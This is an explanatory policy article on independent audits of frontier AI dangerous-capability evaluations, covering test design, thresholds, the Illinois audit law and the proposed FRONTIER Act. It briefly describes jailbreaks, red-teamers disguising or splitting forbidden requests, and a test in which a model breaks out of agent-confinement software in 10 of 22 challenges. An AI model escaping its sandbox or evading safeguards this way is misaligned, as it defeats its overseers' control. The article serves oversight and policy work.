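# Audit requirements for dangerous-capability evaluations of frontier AI models

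## What dangerous-capability evaluations are and what it means to audit them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause mass harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the control systems of a power grid. The companies that build frontier models run these tests on their own products, usually before release. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model near the limit of current capability, which US state laws define as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In an audit, an independent party examines claims, practices or results against stated criteria and issues a signed report, as accountants do for company finances. Outsiders seldom audit dangerous-capability evaluations, although Illinois has now made yearly audits mandatory and a bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go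 further.

The tests measure what a model could do, which may differ considerably from what it does for an ordinary user. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a determined person may get round the refusal with a trick prompt (a "jailbreak"). Testers therefore try to draw out the model's best performance through prompting, tools, extra training and repeated attempts, a process called elicitation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published alongside the company's flagship model, describes some biology tests that used a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse the way the public one does.

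### What the tests look for

Biological and chemical weapons usually form one category. Within it, OpenAI prioritizes biology because its worst outcomes are more severe, and it defines two levels of danger. A model at the "High" level can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. A model at the "Critical" level can help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle on its own. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices mainly lack laboratory skill, especially the hands-on knowledge that nobody writes down, which is why so many of the biology tests ask the model to work out why an experiment failed.

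Cyber tests measure whether a model can find flaws in software and write exploits, programs that use a flaw to take control of a machine. Tests of autonomous action measure how much a model can do without human direction, and the concerns here include harm that a model causes without a malicious user. In OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, for example, a model faces 22 challenges in which it tries to break through software similar to what the company uses internally to run and confine its agents. Astra succeeded at 10 of them, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded at one.

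The last capability is AI research itself, which matters because a model that speeds up its developer's work could bring all the other capabilities sooner. OpenAI gave Astra 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below the company's threshold for High in this category.

### Question sets, agent tasks and human trials

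A set of questions is the cheapest form of test, but it can still take a lot of work to write. For TroubleshootingBench, one of OpenAI's biology tests, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves. They changed several steps of any procedure that came from a publication so that the model could not have read the answer online. They then wrote three questions for each procedure, each with a realistic mistake and a description of the failed result. Twelve other experts took the test to establish what a good human score is.

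In an agent task, the model gets a computer, tools and a goal, and graders look at what it achieved. ExploitGym, a public cyber test, contains 869 known software flaws. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack on a remote target and bring back a secret string, with no credit for partial progress. A second AI system checks that the model used the intended flaw and not a shortcut.

Trials with human participants, often called uplift studies, come closest to measuring how much an AI model would help someone cause harm. Researchers give some participants the model and others only ordinary resources such as web search, set them all the same practical task, and compare how far each group gets. These trials are slow and expensive, and nobody can ethically run one on a real weapon, so developers rely on the other two forms of evaluation. OpenAI counts earlier laboratory uplift studies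 among its biology evidence and says that further ones "may ultimately change this conclusion".

### From a score to a decision

A developer's safety framework is its written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed. These thresholds are described in words, such as "meaningful assistance to novices", but tests produce scores, so the developer also has to choose the score on each test that will count as a warning. OpenAI calls these scores indicative thresholds. For three of its four biology tests for the High capability level, it used the score of a human expert at roughly the 80th percentile. For the fourth, it used the score obtained by giving the most common expert answer to each question.

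| OpenAI's High-level biology test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA (published procedures) | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished procedures) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

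Astra passed the threshold on three of four tests, and OpenAI used its judgment, rather than a formula, to treat the model as High "precautionarily". The result on the tacit-knowledge test depended on the decision to count refusals as successes. OpenAI also suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed are saturated, meaning that recent models score too well for the tests to distinguish a dangerous model from a merely good one. For three newer tests of the Critical level, OpenAI admits that setting any threshold is difficult, and it chose provisional ones after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

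The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, describes the usual process as a capability assessment followed by a mitigation assessment. If the model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the company's leadership decides.

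### Two determinations of September 2026

OpenAI's framework rates a model Critical in cyber if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a high-level goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did. No model had posed a risk at that level before, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

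The evidence varied in kind and quality. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test built from known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI discounted the score because the model had probably seen some of those flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. So OpenAI assembled 20 newer flaws, and while working on them Astra found and exploited two previously unknown ones.

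The strongest evidence came from experts who had the model attack a real browser and a real operating system, supervising it without giving hints. According to OpenAI, Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that their copy lacked some of the protections in the commercial release and asked for an attack on the official version, which took Astra 12 more hours. The outside security firm Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in its main test, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. It is debatable whether these results amount to "many hardened systems". OpenAI took the more cautious reading, so it delayed parts of Astra's development and release and limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. It later judged its new safeguards sufficient and released the model on 3 September.

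Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5. Its framework has two chemical and biological thresholds, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated 22 September, places it above CB-1 and below CB-2. The summary bases this largely on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, a version of Anthropic's previous top model. According to the summary, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2, so it could not readily stand in for scarce human experts. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the biological safeguards it already used for two earlier models. Arguing by comparison is reasonable, but it makes the new finding only as reliable as the old one. The threshold had also changed, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists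 an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's framework.

Neither case suggests bad faith, but in both the company wrote the threshold, chose most of the tests, interpreted the results and decided which safeguards were sufficient. The public gets an account of the reasoning without the underlying records. OpenAI, for example, describes its published account of Astra's safeguards as a summary of a fuller internal report. Developers can also run out of useful tests, which makes the conclusions depend even more on their judgment. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi complained that the autonomy tests for an earlier Anthropic model were saturated and that the company was "going on vibes".

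### How calls for outside checks grew

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, voluntarily promised the White House that independent experts would do part of the security testing of their models before release. The companies were left to set the terms. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, follows the approach described in *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies gain powers to verify their claims. New York and Illinois then passed similar laws, and Illinois also required third-party audits.

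*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), published in January 2026 by researchers at more than two dozen organisations, argues that publishing more information is not enough, because many of the details that bear on safety are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. It argues that someone outside the company must see those details and report on them, because otherwise the public depends on firms "checking their own homework", which has gone badly in other industries. The paper adds that outsiders now get access through private contracts, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

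The Frontier Model Forum would give developers more discretion over when to bring in outside assessors and how deep their assessments go. It says that outside assessment can complement internal work without replacing it, that internal teams know their systems best, and that few organisations can yet do such assessments securely and well. All three points are fair, but a mandatory audit takes away at least some of that discretion.

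### Evaluation, red-teaming, verification, audit and certification

People use these five words loosely, sometimes for the same piece of work. To separate them, suppose a developer tests a new model on 100 laboratory-troubleshooting tasks and sets a threshold of 50% for adding safeguards. The model scores 38%, so the developer concludes that no extra safeguards are needed.

The evaluation consists of the 100 tasks, the way the developer ran and graded them, and the resulting 38%. The numbers are plausible, since Astra scored 41% on ProtocolQA against a threshold of 54%. However, OpenAI had three other tests that pointed the opposite way and relied on those, whereas the invented developer bases its whole conclusion on one test.

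Red-teaming is an organised attempt to make the model or its safeguards fail. Red-teamers might spend two weeks disguising requests for forbidden laboratory help or splitting them into harmless-looking pieces, rather than working through the 100 tasks. The developer learns about any weakness they find, but if they find none, a different team or a longer attempt still might.

Verification checks whether a particular claim is true. Here an outsider might rerun the evaluation with the same model, tasks and grading rules to see whether the score is close to 38%. The Forum calls this replication testing and says that it often reveals grading errors, or a model that is surprisingly sensitive to small changes in wording. The scores need not match exactly, because the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Even an exact match would not show whether the tasks were sensible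 ones to set.

An audit covers more than the score. The auditor checks the developer's claims and conduct against stated criteria, which may come from the developer's own framework, a law or a professional standard, and signs a report on the findings. Brundage and colleagues describe a frontier AI audit as both verifying the developer's claims and evaluating its systems and practices, with "deep, secure access to non-public information". The auditor could rerun the tasks or hire red-teamers, but would also want to see things that neither requires, such as the full logs, any earlier runs that the developer left out, and the record of who decided that 38% was low enough.

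Certification is a formal declaration by a recognised body that a developer or a model meets a standard. It usually rests on an audit, which, unlike a certificate, can report that the standard was not met. A hospital or an insurer could rely on the certificate without reading anything else, which is useful but risky. If the hypothetical developer gave the model better tools a month later, the 38% figure might no longer describe it, but the certificate would remain unchanged.

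Outsiders worked on both of the September models, and most of the work the developers describe was evaluation or red-teaming. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two external evaluators that tested the model before release, Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic reported that external testing agreed with its own finding on AI research. METR (2026) disclosed that it worked unpaid, had ten business days of access to the model for its capability tests, and let Anthropic review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text. Its tests concerned AI research and did not cover the chemical and biological finding. METR wrote that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold".

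## The three questions an audit can answer

An auditor who examines a dangerous-capability evaluation can try to answer three questions. The compliance question is whether the developer did what its safety framework, or the law, required. The auditor answers it mostly by reading records of what people did and when. The adequacy question is whether the framework and safeguards would reduce the risk enough if everyone followed them, so the auditor has to judge how much risk remains. The validity question is whether the test results support the developer's conclusion, so the auditor has to know how staff built, ran and graded the tests.

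### One evaluation, examined three ways

In the earlier invented example, a developer's model scored 38% on 100 laboratory-troubleshooting tasks, below the 50% threshold for extra safeguards. Suppose the developer's framework contains four commitments: staff will run the tasks before every release, they will grade the answers with a fixed key, the company will add safeguards if the model scores 50% or more, and a named executive will sign the decision.

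An auditor checking compliance finds logs showing that staff ran all 100 tasks three weeks before release. She regrades a sample, gets the same marks, and sees the executive's signature. The model's score of 38 is below the threshold of 50, so the company had no duty to add anything, and an honest auditor has to report that it complied.

To judge adequacy, the auditor starts with the 50% threshold. Suppose the company's files show that someone picked it because it was a round number. Suppose too that a trial with human novices had found that a model scoring 30% already doubled the share of people who completed a harmless version of the same laboratory procedure. The framework would then let a dangerous model through even if the staff followed it perfectly. The framework also doesn't commit the company to retesting the model when the model gets better tools.

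To check validity, the auditor reads the model's answers and finds that it refused 20 of the 100 tasks, which the company marked as failures. The model's true score could therefore be anywhere from 38%, if it could have solved none of the 20, to 58%, which is above the threshold, if it could have solved them all. The company could have narrowed this range by testing a version that does not refuse, as OpenAI did in some of its biology tests. Without that test, the 38% partly measures the model's willingness to answer, so the company cannot infer from it that the model lacks the ability.

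Fixing the evaluation would not fix the plan, because a model that really scored 38% would still get no safeguards. Conversely, a company with a sensible threshold and sound tests could break its framework without making anyone less safe, for example by forgetting to get the executive's signature.

Which question an issue falls under depends partly on what the developer has promised. If this company had committed to testing a version of the model that does not refuse, leaving out that test would have been a breach, and the compliance auditor would have caught it. A compliance audit can therefore cover validity and adequacy, but only where the framework or the law sets requirements for them.

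### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois has chosen the compliance question. Section 10(d) of the engrossed text (the version that the first chamber passed) of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer, from 2028, to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section".

Section 10 requires the developer to write a framework, publish it, implement it and comply with it. The developer must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, send the state its summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. So the auditor has to check both whether the framework meets the law's requirements and whether the developer follows it.

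The check against the law is fairly light. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased models, incidents and internal use. For example, the developer must describe how it defines and assesses thresholds, but the section sets no level that a threshold must meet. The developer must also describe how it reviews whether its safeguards are adequate before deciding to deploy a model. An auditor can confirm that this review took place without agreeing with its result.

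The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including access to people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. The signed report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements to the company's compliance processes. It must also assess in detail the company's internal controls, meaning the people, powers and procedures it uses to make sure that staff follow its rules. The auditor need not give an opinion on whether the framework is good enough or whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

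An auditor could still examine validity under the rule on misleading statements. If the invented developer published its 38% result as evidence that the model posed no biological danger, and left out the 20 refusals, an auditor might ask whether it had misled the public about catastrophic risk. But the rule exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, so it is a weak basis for examining every evaluation.

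Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a summary of the signed law by the Skadden lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), describes a yearly audit with the same auditing standard, the same finding of substantial compliance and the same assessment of internal controls, but words the audit's scope differently, as compliance with "the Act's obligations". Read literally, that would add duties from outside section 10, such as reporting safety incidents within 72 hours and protecting whistleblowers, but the auditor would still be checking compliance. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, also keeps the engrossed bill's limits on what counts as a catastrophic risk: a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property.

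### The two tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The federal proposal would add an adequacy assessment, but only for the biggest companies. Under its June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, large developers would have hired independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private bodies licensed by the federal government. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that IVOs would have both verified compliance with the law and assessed the adequacy of frameworks and safeguards. The draft did not separate these two jobs into tiers. The version introduced in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers them in separate sections.

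| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Large and very large | Very large only |
| Subject | Whether the developer followed its published framework | Whether the framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards are adequate |
| Measure | The developer's own commitments | "Acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" |
| Main finding | Substantial compliance, with any material deviations | Adequacy, with any weaknesses and the corrective actions needed |
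| Timing | Yearly | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |

The compliance audit closely resembles the Illinois one, and it also includes an assessment of internal controls. It is narrower, because the auditor examines compliance with the developer's framework rather than with a whole section of the law.

The upper tier, which the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* puts at roughly five companies, would have both. The IVO would have to identify any failure or weakness in a developer's risk management, for internal use of models as well as public releases, and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about them, and the IVO would have another seven to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. If the IVO later concluded that new information or new capabilities undermined a favourable finding, it would have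 to report the change within seven days, whereas a compliance auditor has no such duty between yearly audits.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

Everything in the upper tier depends on the phrase "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines it as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, calls this definition the benchmark for IVO assessment.

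The bill contains no formula. The simplest reading is a comparison of expected values: multiply the probability of each catastrophe by its cost, add up the results, and see whether the total is smaller than the expected benefit. For a single possible catastrophe, the condition is

p × L < B

where p is the probability of the catastrophe once the safeguards are in place, L is the loss it would cause, and B is the expected benefit. Suppose that a model will bring $100 billion of benefits in a year and that the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. At a probability of 1% the expected loss is $10 billion, so the safeguards are acceptable. At 15% the expected loss is $150 billion, and they are not.

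In this example the break-even probability is 10%. For a model with only $20 billion of benefits it would be 2%. The test therefore sets no fixed limit on risk, and it allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. It also compares only totals, so a developer whose safeguards left a 4% risk in the $100 billion case would pass even if a cheap additional measure could halve that risk. People who think nobody should impose a 4% chance of catastrophe on others for commercial benefit will object to the test even if the risk estimate is accurate.

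Supporters can answer that every rule allowing the release of a powerful model accepts some risk, and that ignoring possible benefits, such as medical discoveries or better defences against attack, could leave people worse off overall. That is a sensible reason to count benefits, but an IVO would still need numbers for them, and the bill does not settle whose benefits count or over what period. The probabilities of unprecedented disasters are even harder to estimate. In the $20 billion case, an IVO that put the risk at 1% would approve the safeguards and one that put it at 3% would reject them, and it is hard to imagine evidence that could decide between those estimates.

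The definition of catastrophic risk also favors benefits in the comparison, because benefits of any size count. Only single incidents above the bill's limits for deaths, injuries and property damage count as risk, and only if they happen in certain ways, such as help with a weapon that is not publicly available or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

The bill would require each organisation that applies for a licence to propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would judge whether they were adequate and issue minimum requirements for assessments. This would allow methods to improve without a new law, but Congress would be requiring a judgement of adequacy before anyone had agreed how to make one.

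### The bill's progress

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July with two co-sponsors from each party. It was referred to two House committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no further steps as of September. The original bill would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in areas that include third-party auditing, and Trahan's office named the Illinois law as one of this clause's targets.

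On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a new version under which more protective state laws would survive, but she had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte and would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

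Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced, and it may then compete with another bill. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

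### Whether compliance audits reward weak frameworks

If the federal bill fails, Illinois will have compliance audits but no required adequacy assessment. Even if it passes, the same will be true for large developers below the upper tier. One argument against this arrangement is that it gives developers a reason to promise less.

1. A compliance auditor measures the developer mainly against the developer's own framework.
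2. The developer writes the framework and has wide discretion over how much to promise.
3. A precise or demanding promise is easier to break, and a breach of it is easier to prove, than a vague or undemanding one.
4. A reported breach is costly to the developer, and a clean report is valuable.
5. A developer can therefore improve its chances of a clean report by promising less, even if the risk stays the same or grows.

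A company might promise to give its model ten attempts at every task and to obtain reviews from two outside biologists before release, then manage only eight attempts and one review. Its audit report would list these deviations. A less careful company that promised "appropriate testing" and "expert input where warranted" might have no deviations listed, even if it gave its model a single attempt and consulted nobody.

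The first two premises are true of the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit and mostly true in Illinois, where the auditor also checks whether the framework covers the ten topics. The third needs qualifying, because both texts refer to substantial compliance and material deviations, so an auditor could treat a missing signature as trivial. But vague thresholds are hard to breach. If OpenAI had decided that Astra fell short of its loosely worded Critical threshold for cyber, a compliance auditor would have struggled to call that a violation.

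The federal bill would make the fourth premise especially strong. Large developers would be legally required to follow their own frameworks and could be fined up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a violation counted separately. A strict framework would therefore increase a company's legal exposure as well as its risk of embarrassment.

Government can set minimum rules for frameworks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), about the June draft, mentions a power for the Secretary of Commerce to set "minimum quality standards". The July bill requires the Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and to review them every year. These could do a lot of good if they required, for example, testing model versions that do not refuse requests, or giving the evidence behind each threshold. Requiring only a paragraph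 on each topic, as Illinois more or less does, would do little.

The bill also has a gap. Trahan's office says frameworks must meet these minimum requirements, but the audit clause directs the auditor only to the developer's published framework. Officials would presumably have to check that framework against the federal minimum.

Publication also gives some protection. Both texts require the developer to publish its framework, to justify any material change within 30 days, and to publish the audit report with redactions. Customers, journalists and rival companies could see that one developer had promised ten attempts and another "appropriate testing". A company that lowered its standards would have to explain the change in public, though the explanation would not have to be convincing. Publication only works as a protection if people read the framework alongside the audit report.

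Auditors may also resist vague criteria. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of financial accounts, practitioners may accept an engagement only if the criteria are suitable. Among other things, the criteria must be clear and complete enough for different practitioners to reach reasonably consistent conclusions. An auditor who applied this requirement strictly might decline to certify compliance with a promise of "appropriate testing". It is uncertain whether the phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" in the Illinois law would have this effect.

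Defenders of compliance audits can also point out that adequacy has no agreed measure. An auditor can prove that staff skipped a test, but cannot prove in the same way that a 50% threshold is too high. Even OpenAI, which knows its own models best, has only provisional thresholds for its newest biology tests. An adequacy opinion could easily replace the developer's guess with the assessor's. Adequacy findings should therefore be modest, but the incentive to write weak frameworks remains, and finding a defect is easier than proving that a plan is sufficient. An assessor doesn't need a complete theory of acceptable risk to notice that the invented company never retests a model after giving it better tools.

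On balance, the argument is sound for compliance audits used alone. No one yet knows how strongly developers will respond to the incentive, because the first Illinois audits are not due until 2028. Strict minimum rules would weaken the incentive more than publication would, because they would prevent developers from promising too little.

### The objection that no accepted standards exist

NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, has made the more basic objection that no accepted standards for such audits exist. At a conference on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads another technology trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wanted lawmakers to first define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He suggested drawing on bodies such as the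 International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

"Standards" here means both rules for conducting an audit and criteria for judging what is audited. Accountants have long had rules for how to gather evidence, keep records, stay independent and phrase a conclusion, and most of these carry over to AI. But there is no accepted account of what a good dangerous-capability evaluation or a sufficient safeguard looks like. Without one, two competent auditors could examine the invented developer's 38% and disagree about whether it justified the release.

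The objection is therefore fairly weak against a compliance audit. The auditor compares conduct with a published framework and a statute, both of which already exist, and can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without a settled science of biological risk. The objection is much stronger against audits of adequacy and validity. The drafting of the FRONTIER Act may reflect this problem, since the federal bill uses "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods" where the Illinois text uses auditing "standards".

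Waiting for standards also has a drawback, because auditors learn what to standardise partly by doing audits. Illinois has left about 18 months between signing and the first audit duties, and Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before then. The federal bill would let IVOs propose methods and let the Under Secretary reject poor ones. Neither arrangement guarantees good standards by the deadline, so early auditors would have to explain their criteria in enough detail for others to criticise.

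ISO might help less than Schruers hopes. Its existing standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation runs its processes and sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. Certification against it could make compliance easier to document, which was the benefit he mentioned, but it would not settle whether a biological threshold is adequate.

### How readers may misread a clean report

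A truthful report on the invented developer would contain the sentence "the developer substantially complied with its framework", even though the auditor had no duty to question the 50% threshold and perhaps never saw the 20 refusals. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model could easily take that sentence to mean that independent experts had found the model safe. Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for a similar problem, in which people assume that a clean audit of a company's accounts means the business is healthy and free of fraud.

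The publication rules could make the misunderstanding more likely. Under both the Illinois rules and the federal bill, the developer publishes a "high-level summary" of the findings along with the redacted report, and most people will read only the summary. Illinois prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, which should discourage a company from advertising a compliance finding as proof of safety. The corresponding prohibition in the FRONTIER Act applies to developers' published reports on new models but does not mention audit summaries.

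Both texts require the compliance auditor to describe the methodology and the information reviewed, so a careful reader could work out which question the auditor had answered. But neither requires the auditor to state plainly that it did not assess whether the framework was adequate or whether the tests supported the developer's conclusions. One sentence would be enough, like the one METR used to limit the scope of its work on Claude Opus 5.5.

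## Which developers and models are covered, and when an audit is due

California and New York regulate almost the same companies as Illinois, but neither requires an independent audit, as the law firm Cooley points out. The FRONTIER Act would use different tests of company size, and the European Union expects outside evaluations of individual models.

### Coverage rules in five laws

| | Training compute (operations) | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside audit or evaluation | Start |
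|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in the previous year | No test | Yearly compliance audit | 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in the previous year | No test | None | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in the previous year | No test | None | 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), large developers | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million in 36 months | At least $1 billion in 36 months | Yearly compliance audit | One year after enactment |
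| FRONTIER Act (bill), very large developers | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion in 36 months | At least $10 billion in 36 months | The same audit, plus an IVO assessment at least every six months | IVO: one year after the government licenses the first one with capacity |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Over 10^25 | No test | No test | External evaluation under a voluntary code, with exemptions | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

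A company has to meet every test in its row. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), most of California's duties apply only to developers that meet both the compute and the revenue test. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has to publish a basic report about it but is exempt from the heavier duties. The same is true in Illinois, where a smaller company doesn't need an auditor.

SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, legally requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the state has no systematic way to check for violations and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

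New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally applied more widely. It defined large developers by a $100 million threshold for spending on compute and covered some smaller models trained on the output of larger ones. A 2026 amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

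Under the New York law, a company is not a frontier developer if it only uses, hosts or licenses someone else's model, or builds applications on it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. That exclusion seems right for a hospital that buys a chatbot, but it also applies to a start-up that connects a frontier model to laboratory equipment, even if the connection makes the model much more dangerous.

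In Illinois, a company that becomes a large developer has 90 days before it must comply with the audit requirement. If its revenue first passed $500 million in 2028, it would qualify at the start of 2029 and have until about the beginning of April to comply. The engrossed text from the Illinois General Assembly sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a first failure to have an audit and up to $3 million for later ones. It also requires large developers to register with the state from January 2027. The state will publish the list, so the public should know a year before the audit requirement begins which developers expect an audit. A developer may comply with a federal law instead, but only if that law requires audits at least roughly as strict.

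### External evaluation under the EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's thresholds apply to the model, regardless of the company's size. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives them as 10^23 operations for a general-purpose model and 10^25 for one with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models. Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties, which are set out in the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company may show by other means that it complies with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information or access to a model, or order a recall.

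Companies that sign the Code agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their models, and to give those evaluators adequate access. This is narrower than an audit, because the evaluators do not have to report on whether the company kept its promises. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exemptions: a developer may skip the external evaluation if it has shown the model to be comparably safe, or if it cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

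The talk *The EU Code of Practice* illustrates the exemption for safe models with Anthropic's large, medium and small models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If Anthropic shows that Opus is safe and puts similar safeguards on the other two, it has little left to do for them. This avoids a lot of duplicate testing, and a smaller model from the same family is usually less capable. But the developer makes the comparison itself, and any mistake in the evaluation of Opus would carry over to Sonnet and Haiku.

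The exemption for companies that cannot find an evaluator is harder to assess, because "reasonable efforts" could mean a few emails or a long public search. Soder and Oueslati had urged the Code's drafters, in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (2025), to require outside assessment by default and to excuse a company only after a four-week search. A fixed period is easier to check, and it gives new evaluation firms some confidence that they will have customers. Without any exemption, though, a shortage of evaluators could stop a company from releasing a model that nobody had found to be dangerous.

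### How to estimate training compute

A developer can estimate the compute for a training run before it starts:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words that the model reads. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only the active ones. For each token, training uses about two operations per active parameter (one multiplication and one addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to improve that prediction.

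For a model with 500 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, this gives

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25

which is about 10^26. Strictly, the model falls 1% short of the American threshold, though it exceeds the European one almost ten times over. If the developer trained it on another 700 billion tokens, only about 2% more text, it would become a frontier model in all three states. The rule of thumb is much too rough to settle such a close case, so an auditor would want the developer's records of the computers it used and for how long.

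Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### What a compute threshold misses

Developers do much of their work on a model after its first training run. The three state laws and the federal bill count this later training toward the computing threshold, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by dividing one large run into stages. Later training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. The texts are unclear on whether the computing used to generate these attempts also counts, which could matter a lot for models trained on long tasks.

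It is also unclear how the threshold applies when two companies share the training. Suppose that company A publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and company B adds 2 × 10^25. The total is above the threshold, but neither company crossed it alone. New York's definition, in the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that B is not a frontier developer. The Illinois wording is more ambiguous. California's vetoed SB 1047 had an explicit rule. According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, a company that fine-tuned another's model would have become responsible for the result only if it used more than $10 million and 3 × 10^25 operations. B used fewer operations than that, so A would have remained responsible for B's version.

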